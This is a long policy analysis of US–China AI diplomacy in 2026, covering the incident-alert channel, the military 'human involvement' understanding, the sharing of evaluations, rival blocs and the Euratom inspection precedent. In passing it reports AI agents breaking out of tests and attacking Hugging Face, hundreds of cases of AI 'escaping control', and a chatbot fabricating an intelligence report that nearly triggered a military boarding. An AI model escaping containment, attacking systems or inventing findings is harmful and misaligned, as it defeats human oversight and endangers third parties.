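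The trade negotiators took over most of the work. Fudan University explains that these teams already met often, so they offered a more stable channel than a new group of diplomats and scientists would have. The university also expected the negotiators to steer the AI talks towards trade matters such as export controls.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing didn't answer immediately. China accepted a channel within a week.

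Two days before the New York meeting, CNN had reported a near miss, which the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026) retells. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

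Wang suggests that this story explains the incident channel, because one followed the other so closely. Neither government has made that connection. The leaders had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and by July Reuters had reported, citing sources, that AI talks would take place in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The near miss may have made the channel more urgent, but it can't have started the talks.

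Trump didn't seem to want much from the September summit. On 24 September, the day of his main meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces the post. The two governments announced the dialogue and the channel after Xi's visit ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

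| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

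The two governments use different words for the same substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China kept calling it AI in both English and Chinese. Using Trump's term would have made no technical difference to Beijing, so this is a small case of a word marking allegiance. The difference didn't hold up the agreement, since each government used its own term at home.

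The White House also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

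### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump had also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

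Trump can, without contradiction, accept an understanding with China and reject rules written by an international body. But rejecting such rules limits how widely a bilateral deal could apply. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. If Washington won't turn an understanding with China into a wider standard, other countries will be protected only by what the two powers do voluntarily.

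Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he instead said that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes both versions.

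The first version would bar a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically, which several navies already allow. The second would still permit this because it covers only large operations, though nobody has said how large. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

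Neither version would have prevented the near miss with the cargo ship. Humans were involved throughout, and the problem arose because the first of them believed the chatbot. A useful rule would have to cover how people check what an AI system tells them before they act on it. Such a rule would be harder to explain in one sentence on television, and it would be much harder for a rival to see whether it was being followed.

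### Has the dialogue met?

In a loose sense, the US–China exchanges have begun. Both governments called the November session the "next" one, so they evidently counted the New York talks as an exchange. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those talks as part of consultations on trade.

There is no public record of a separate session between officials in November. Wang expected one in Shenzhen, and Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there, but neither Bessent's interview afterwards nor the Chinese ministry's account, as EconoTimes summarises it, mentions a separate meeting of officials. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may be treating the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue.

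Neither government has published a list of participants in the talks. Bessent and Greer have led for the United States and He for China, and all three are mainly economic officials. The American experts who would be most useful in the talks work at CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, so Bessent doesn't control them. He has also had to play down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Several Chinese institutions test models, and Beijing hasn't said which would take part.

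### What sharing a test would involve

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That is the fullest official description so far. An AI-generated summary printed above The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) changed this to a plan to "share testing methods". That sounds like a larger commitment, since two testers can exchange best practices by handing over documents that are already on their websites.

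Bessent didn't name any methods. The options run from nearly free to very sensitive.

| What the two sides could exchange | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Published guidance and risk lists | Almost none |
| Explanations of how they choose the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring | Low, if they leave out special techniques |
| Results and code from running a public test on a model anyone can download | Low, but possibly embarrassing |
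| Private test questions and attacks | High: developers could train on the questions, and attackers could use the attacks |
| Access to unreleased models | Very high: it could expose trade secrets and military uses |

The third row looks like the best place to start. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same public hacking test on a downloadable model such as GLM-5.2, then compare their code and the model's full answers. Neither would have to reveal a secret model. They would probably find differences in their methods, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024, and fixing those would make later claims about each other's models easier to believe.

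Secrecy would cause problems soon after that. Some test questions are dangerous in themselves, and good elicitation methods are sensitive too. If American testers have found a way to get a model to finish 70% of a set of hacking tasks instead of 40%, explaining it would show others how to get better hacking from any similar model, including models that China's military might use.

American law adds another obstacle. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, has been on the Entity List since March 2025. American companies can still share published tests with it, but their lawyers may be as cautious about private conversations as they were after Huawei was listed in 2019.

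Brookings proposes a modest agenda that avoids most of this. Each side would share its tools for a few narrowly defined risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Red lines and limits on releasing models would come after the two sides had built some trust. Talks on regulation or export controls would proceed separately.

Some former American officials who want the talks told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that discussing safety gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This less cooperative reason for the talks may help persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials good cause to say very little.

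Experts outside government can speak more freely than officials. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of "Track Two" meetings, in which American and Chinese specialists from universities and think tanks discuss the dangers of AI. These specialists can't commit their governments to anything, but they could draft a definition or a test procedure for officials to adopt.

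### What an incident channel needs

Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link, which was never a telephone, began in 1963 as a teleprinter line, partly because written messages are harder to misunderstand than an interpreter's version of a tense call. Setting up a line is the easy part, and the two sides would need to agree on much more before they could rely on it.

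**The two governments need a shared definition of an incident.** Wang cites a British research group, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026. Reporting all of them would mean about ten messages a day, and officials would soon stop reading them. The American proposal covered only incidents that threaten national security. Wang says the governments haven't settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and that China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone. China's concern is reasonable, because a government could use its own definition to demand information while reporting nothing itself.

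The cargo ship case shows why the definition of an incident matters. The chatbot made a mistake that people nearly acted on, but it didn't escape control or attack anything. A definition based on harm would exclude the case because no harm occurred, while one that included near misses would require the Pentagon to tell Beijing about an operation it won't discuss in public.

**The two countries need a shared severity scale for AI incidents**, so that the side receiving a report knows whether to alert a minister immediately. Nuclear safety has had such a scale since 1990, with seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. For AI, the two countries could begin with the scales they already use for hacking. The American one runs from 0 to 5, and China sorts network incidents into four grades. Officials could match the two scales with some staff work, even if the governments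 had little trust in each other. The result would still leave out events that don't involve hacking, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

**Both governments need named contacts** who are on duty at all hours and allowed to act. Bessent negotiated the channel for the United States, but a finance ministry isn't an obvious place to handle a runaway AI system overnight. Wang reports that nobody on the Chinese side has clearly taken responsibility for the channel. The contacts also have to answer when called. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a telephone link for 15 years.

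**They need a way to check reports.** Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese hospital network, and Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that it was an accident. If Washington calls only after Beijing complains, the call is nearly worthless, because a deliberate attacker would also blame a runaway AI. A call that comes before anyone in China has noticed is much better evidence. If American officials would make that early call in 60% of real accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, it raises the probability of an accident to

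0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a deadline for reporting would be valuable even without inspectors. The sender could support its report with computer logs, which the hospital could compare with its own. Logs can also reveal what the laboratory was testing. Accidents that stay inside a laboratory are harder still to verify, since a rival has nothing to compare with the report and may never learn that they happened.

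| Element | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The channel itself | Agreed in September, with no public sign that it was working |
| Shared definition | None published |
| Severity scale | None shared; each country grades hacking incidents at home |
| Named contacts | None published |
| Way to check reports | None published |

Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials had talked in New York about sharing information on risks and giving early warnings. They may therefore have private drafts of some of these. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. That might serve for an incident like the one with the ship, but it would be less suitable for an accident at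 a private company.

Even an unfinished channel has some value. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis. A monthly test message would be an easy way to begin. It would show whether anyone answers, and officials could practise on invented cases without revealing real ones.

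### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the most systematic answer. They assess four areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities (everywhere or mainly for the rival), expose sensitive information, or give one side a chance to harm the other, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

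| Area | Example | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about how a country uses its AI chips without seeing the model | Among the most suitable |
| Protocols | An agreed procedure for responding to an incident | Among the most suitable |
| Infrastructure | Shared systems for identifying AI agents | Needs more caution |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Needs more caution |

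Verification suits cooperation between the US and China because both sides want methods that work without revealing secrets, and because better ways of checking whether a promise is kept do little to make models more powerful. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly set out who does what and when. Shared infrastructure is riskier because it could give a rival access to a country's systems. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also risky because they can reveal both what a country's models can do and how to make them do it.

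The ranking is researchers' judgement about broad areas rather than a measurement, and each area contains both safe and risky projects. For example, researchers can safely discuss how to count attempts in a test, but not share a private bank of questions on pathogens. The ranking also concerns the risks of cooperating more than the benefits, so a project that is safe to share could still achieve very little.

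By these criteria, the two governments have chosen one good topic, the incident channel, which is a protocol, and one difficult one, testing before release, which falls under evaluations. The exchange of best practices that Bessent described is at the safer end of evaluation work, though. Neither government has publicly put verification on the agenda. This is unfortunate because the military understanding and any future guardrails will be hard to trust without it, and researchers could start on the methods before their governments agree on anything to verify.

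### Four days before the summit

The San Francisco Declaration came on 15 November, and the Commerce Department's new chip rules followed on 16 November. Trump and Xi still agreed to the guardrails and the understanding on military AI when they met on 19 November. Similarly, when American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of copying American models by training on their output, China rejected the accusation but still sent its negotiators to New York.

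So a government can form a group against its rival and talk to that rival about safety in the same week. China's choice not to cancel part of the Shenzhen programme over chips is evidence of this, because it has broken off useful talks before. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

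But one coincidence can't show that building blocs is harmless. Without the chip rules, the summit might have produced a definition of an incident, or a proper session of the dialogue with testers in the room. The results in Shenzhen were also so vague that the two sides could have agreed to them despite almost any quarrel. Xi gave up nothing by agreeing to undefined guardrails, so his agreement is weak evidence that he was still willing to make a significant concession.

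China had other reasons to keep the meeting on track. The two countries were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce was due to expire in January. The trade talks may have kept the chip dispute from disrupting the AI talks. If so, a failure in the trade talks could hurt the AI talks. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal would both test the détente.

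Any damage would probably also take more than three days to appear. A Chinese official who planned to share a test procedure might quietly decide not to, and outsiders would see only slow talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an incident, or the names of the people who will answer the line, would be better evidence of cooperation than another friendly meeting.

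## Whether rival groups help or hinder an agreement on frontier AI risk

Many governments have already joined rival groups, so a wider agreement on frontier AI would have to start from that division. Some people see the groups as a useful first step, because a few like-minded states can work out strict rules and let others in later. Others think the groups make agreement less likely, because each side learns to distrust the other's methods. The history of nuclear inspection partly supports both views, and suggests that a lot depends on whether outsiders can check a group's work.

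### Starting with the keenest states

Many international organisations start small and grow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that this can be a rational way to design them. They assumed that states want different amounts of cooperation, that an agreement including everyone from the start has to suit the reluctant ones, and that if keen founders set a demanding rule first, later applicants have to accept it to join. So a group that starts with the keenest states should end up with deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody.

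Suppose nine states want safety rules of strictness 1 to 9, respectively. Each will accept a rule up to four steps stricter than it would like, because membership has other benefits. Once a rule is set, changing it requires every member's consent. If all nine negotiate together, the rule can't be stricter than 5, or the first state will walk out. If the states at 7, 8 and 9 start alone, they can settle on 8. The states at 4, 5 and 6 will then join, and they can't loosen the rule unless the founders agree. This leaves six states with a rule of 8, instead of nine with a rule of 5.

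The political scientist Michael Gilligan objected in 2004 that this trade-off between breadth and depth exists only if every member must do the same thing. If an agreement lets each state promise a different amount, as tariff agreements do, reluctant members don't hold back keen ones. An AI agreement could work this way, with one shared test and a different safety threshold in each country.

Who stays outside an agreement matters more for AI than for trade. Three states in the example never join. That would be tolerable in a trade agreement, because they would mostly hurt themselves, but a dangerous AI model can do harm far from the country that built it. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so a strict club without the United States and China would leave out most of the models it was meant to control.

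The club-first argument also depends on having founders who want strict safety rules, but countries joined Pax Silica for chips, minerals and investment, and its leader prefers light regulation. The EU is a better fit because it already has binding rules for the most capable models and can apply them to foreign developers who want European customers.

### Two negotiators instead of 190

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups find it easier than large ones to provide something everyone benefits from. People who apply this to AI reason that 190 states form 17,955 pairs, any of which could quarrel, while two blocs form only one. If each leader can speak for its bloc, two negotiators can settle most of an agreement and then bring in the other states.

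Rival superpowers have drafted a global arms treaty together before, with partial success. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries then secured changes, and most of the world eventually joined. But the drafts left the article on inspections blank, because the two superpowers couldn't yet agree on a text that America's European allies would also accept.

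Neither Washington nor Beijing can speak for its group on AI. Several EU members hesitated over the San Francisco Declaration even though Washington wanted them to sign, and Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO without letting Beijing set their foreign policy. Washington and Beijing could still make a deal that bound only themselves, which would cover most frontier models, but they don't need Pax Silica or WAICO for that.

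### Having the methods ready

Good tests take years to develop, and political openings are short and hard to predict. If friendly governments do the technical work now, a wider group can use it when an opening comes. This is roughly the thinking behind the declaration that nine governments and several AI companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want common technical standards for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also want the network of AI safety institutes to help make methods accessible in more regions.

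Nuclear test monitoring is a good precedent for preparing early. In 1976 an international group of experts began working out how to detect underground explosions by exchanging seismic data. The group held large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, so diplomats had a tested system to build on when they finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

However, those experts came from both sides of the Cold War, so their success supports rivals doing technical work together before governments are ready to agree, not doing it in separate camps. Good methods also haven't been enough to bring the treaty into force. The United States and China have both signed it, but neither has ratified it.

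### What separate camps can cost

One argument against rival groups is that adopting a method can become a concession to its sponsor. People judge a proposal partly by who made it, and they associate a bloc's methods with its leader. In a 1980s experiment, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for nuclear disarmament. 90% thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States when the researchers attributed it to President Reagan, compared with 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

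Those were passers-by, and officials with technical advisers may be harder to sway. But officials also have more reason to be suspicious, because both the United States and China use standards to gain influence. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from the Dutch institute Clingendael, describes the American and Chinese approaches to governance as embedded in their technologies. Yet China has adopted ISO's management standard for AI with no apparent reluctance, and both countries use the single 5G standard. The distrust caused by a sponsor's name therefore seems avoidable if a neutral body publishes the method, though that may take years.

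Rival groups can also separate the people who run the tests. In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Cyrus Hodes, who founded AI Safety Connect, warns that rivalry between the United States and China could fracture AI governance before its institutions settle. Chinese testers don't get the kind of help from the Network that let Singapore correct its maths score. Admitting China to the Network would solve only part of this problem, since export controls and military secrecy would still limit what testers could tell one another.

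A third worry is that outsiders will build their own methods, which will be hard to reconcile with the first ones. That happened in payments, although the rival networks still share a message format. It is less of a problem with AI, because a laboratory can run two hacking tests on the same model and report both, but tests of political content are an exception. Even hacking tests could become harder to reconcile once laws and contracts refer to them, because changing a test would then mean changing the law.

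The last drawback of rival groups is that states can choose the weaker rule. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (a co-author of the club-first argument) argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law because they can move to a friendlier forum whenever one becomes inconvenient. Shipowners do something similar when they register ships in countries with light regulation.

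AI developers can't escape European rules by moving abroad if they still want European customers. But they can publish a model's weights from almost anywhere, and a government that dislikes a strict test could adopt a looser foreign one and still call it international. There is no good evidence that countries have joined Pax Silica or WAICO to get a looser test, and neither group has yet published a safety test for them to adopt.

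### China's objection to "small circles"

Chinese officials object to closed "small circles" (or "small cliques") that write rules for everyone else. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the fullest argument for a universal alternative, though it isn't an official government statement. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from Cambridge led the project, and contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes and several European universities.

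AI risks cross borders, so the report argues that no country can control them alone. It also says that export controls and "zero-sum" thinking make countries less able and less willing to cooperate. It therefore recommends a global framework centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards.

The first premise is sound. The second is plausible, but the report overstates it by suggesting that technology controls haven't effectively slowed the spread of AI. An American export licence delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. China dislikes the controls in large part because they do slow some countries down.

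The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. A body can be open to everyone and still leave most countries with little say, as the abstentions of poorer members in SC 42 show. China also has its own group, WAICO. It seems easy to join, so it isn't closed in the same sense, but China proposed it, hosts it and will probably have more influence over it than anyone else.

### America's objection to universal bodies

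The Trump administration reaches the opposite conclusion. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration's two main objections, both set out in its AI Action Plan, are burdensome regulation and Chinese influence.

Washington has some reason to worry about an AI body open to all UN members. Most of them don't build frontier models, so they could vote for rules that mainly burden other countries, and Chinese companies have proposed surveillance standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But a body open to all doesn't have to give every member equal power. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could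 do the same for countries with frontier developers, and Washington would then have much less reason to fear being outvoted.

The American position also has a drawback that officials rarely mention. If the United States accepts AI rules only from groups of friendly countries, China has no reason to accept those rules, and American companies will compete with Chinese developers who don't follow them.

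### Do the powers already agree on the worst risks?

On a more hopeful view, the split matters less than it seems. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that governments with very different political systems are coming to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that people can't reliably control. The article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and finds similar convergence on which models to examine, testing before release, and reporting serious incidents.

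Rival groups haven't stopped countries from reaching similar conclusions about the dangers of frontier AI. China's safety framework and Europe's code of practice, for example, cover some of the same dangers.

The rest of the convergence looks weaker in detail:

| Subject | Evidence of convergence | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to examine | South Korea and China both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations of training | The EU's threshold is ten times lower |
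| Testing before release | A US order of June 2026 sets up early government access, and Chinese frameworks call for tests of extreme risks | The American scheme is voluntary, with access for up to 30 days |
| Reporting incidents | California, New York and China all have reporting rules | New York allows about 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days |

Officials could settle most of these differences if they wanted to. A bigger problem is that each government wants to test models and receive reports itself. China may agree with the United States that a model shouldn't help terrorists make a pathogen, and still refuse to let Americans check whether a Chinese model would. GCSP is probably right that narrow, practical steps are the best place to start. But the shared list of dangers, though it is evidence of what governments fear, is only weak evidence of what they would let a rival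 inspect.

### Euratom and the problem of self-inspection

Western European governments faced a similar question about nuclear inspection in the 1960s. Six of them had signed a treaty in 1957 that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Its inspectors worked for a European institution and could enter civil nuclear plants in member countries to check that nobody had diverted uranium or plutonium from its declared use. The IAEA, which is open to countries worldwide, was also founded in 1957.

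The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and record checks that detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. This requirement applied to every Euratom member except France, which had nuclear weapons and stayed out of the treaty until 1992. The other five didn't want to scrap Euratom's inspectorate, which already worked. They also worried about paying for two sets of inspections and exposing commercial secrets to foreigners. Having the IAEA inspect West Germany but not France might also divide the common market in nuclear materials.

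The Soviet Union objected that Euratom's inspections amounted to self-inspection. The Soviets were mainly worried about West Germany, and they had no reason to trust its allies to report a violation. Euratom couldn't resolve this objection by inspecting more carefully, because all its inspectors worked for the same side.

The treaty's final text allowed a compromise by letting states reach safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together. The five signed the treaty by the end of 1969, but they held back ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed terms. The two organisations and the five signed an agreement in April 1973. Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community by then, so they signed it too.

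Under the agreement, Euratom keeps its own inspectors and accounts, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA can make independent measurements and observations before reaching its own conclusion. This required less trust than mutual recognition would have, because the Soviet Union didn't have to rely on Euratom's findings alone.

The compromise took a long time. The five ratified the treaty in May 1975, and the agreement took effect in February 1977, almost nine years after the treaty opened for signature. The compromise also encouraged others to ask for special terms, including Japan, which wanted treatment no worse than Euratom's and didn't ratify until 1976.

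Keeping two inspectorates was also wasteful. They did much of the same work at the same plants for nearly two decades, until a 1992 agreement called the "New Partnership Approach" removed much of the duplication. Under it, they shared equipment, training and laboratory work and tried to avoid sending two people to do one person's job, but each still drew its own conclusions.

Euratom is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument about groups. Its members had trained inspectors and working methods before the wider treaty existed, as would be expected if starting with a small group helps. But their attachment to those methods delayed the treaty's full application to some of the most important countries it covered.

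### What AI lacks

Inspectors could check one another because nuclear material is a physical quantity. For each plant, they calculate

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 507 kg. Then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error, but inspectors can judge how serious the gap is because the IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount at which it can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. A Soviet scientist and a Belgian one could weigh the same container and get nearly the same answer.

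AI models are harder to track than plutonium because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Even friendly testers got different scores from the same model in the Network's first joint test. Chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium, since inspectors can count them. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of chips, so a count gives only a rough idea of what a country can build.

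Euratom also had the support of the United States, which had relied on it to inspect American-supplied fuel since 1958 and wanted a compromise. The IAEA could check Euratom's work and was acceptable to the Soviet Union, which had a seat on its board. The network of AI safety institutes could fill Euratom's role, but no body with both American and Chinese support has the staff or the legal right to fill the IAEA's.

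The most important difference between the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement on frontier AI is who would face inspection. The treaty required safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union were agreeing on rules for other countries. They also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. With frontier AI, the facilities most in need of inspection are in the United States and China.

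One part of the arrangement could still work for AI. A checker doesn't need to repeat all of a group's tests. Suppose the Network published 100 results, ten of them wrong, and a Chinese or neutral laboratory reran 20 chosen at random. The laboratory would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. The Network would have to publish its instructions and settings, as its own guidance recommends, and the laboratory would need access to the models. These checks could start immediately for models that anyone can download.

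### The call for mandatory testing

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier AI. The appeal followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real systems. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

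*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

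The call isn't binding, and it leaves open the hardest choices, including who would enforce its "mandatory" tests for companies and what threshold would apply. Even so, it goes further than Pax Silica's declaration or WAICO's published aims because it centres on testing and verification.

At the launch, 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. France added its support on 23 September, and Perspektif counted 26 countries by 25 September. The United States, China and Britain had not joined.

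The launch signatories came from several camps. Some countries appear in more than one row of the table, which covers only known memberships.

| Group | Launch signatories that belong to it |
|---|---|
| American treaty allies | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye |
| Pax Silica | Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates |
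| Network of AI safety institutes | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore |
| BRICS | South Africa, the United Arab Emirates |
| WAICO | Kazakhstan |

The other signatories were Bahrain, Ireland and Moldova. The list leans towards friends of the United States, but 12 US treaty allies signed the text and the United States did not. Signing also fails most of the tests for a marker of allegiance. No country had to leave another group to sign, and no bloc leader offered a reward. The call drew fewer signatories from China's side. Kazakhstan is the only one clearly linked to WAICO, though Kenya or South Africa could be among that organisation's African founders.

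China supports the United Nations in general but did not support this call, even though it proposed an institution that UN members would create, which is close to what China says it wants. Beijing may have disliked the demand for independent evaluators with access to models, or preferred to promote WAICO. The organisers may also not have tried hard to recruit China.

Britain's absence is a reason not to read too much into the list. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency. A government with that ambition might stay off a list that the United States hadn't joined so that it could still act as a mediator.

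Britain and Japan, both absent in September, then signed the Paris Declaration in November. The other seven governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to Government.nl. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and it does not set any shared limit on risk.

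The company signatures may matter more than the government ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, accepting commitments that the US government hadn't endorsed. Developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and keep a way to shut down models under their control. These promises are voluntary and heavily qualified, but they give middle powers some influence over frontier developers without waiting for Washington. No Chinese developer signed, so middle powers gained no equivalent influence in China.

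### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United States and China can meet at the United Nations, which neither of their groups controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and include both Americans and Chinese. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits and publish a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

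The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A statement from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes it as the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting devoted to AI governance. Every country could attend without joining a bloc, so attendance was not a sign of allegiance. This makes the dialogue easy to join, but a meeting of more than 190 governments is poorly suited to drafting a test of AI models' hacking abilities.

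The panel is more promising because it can compare evidence without asking anyone to adopt a rival's standard. For example, it could describe how American, Chinese and European testers measure AI models' hacking ability and explain why their scores differ. A government that wouldn't accept a test from CAISI or TC260 might accept a finding that the two bodies' tests measure much the same thing.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has two serious limits. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't help define the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. It also lacks American support. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American scientists still sit on the panel, but without Washington's cooperation it is unlikely to see the private test results that would be most useful. The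 next UN dialogue on AI governance is due in New York in 2027.
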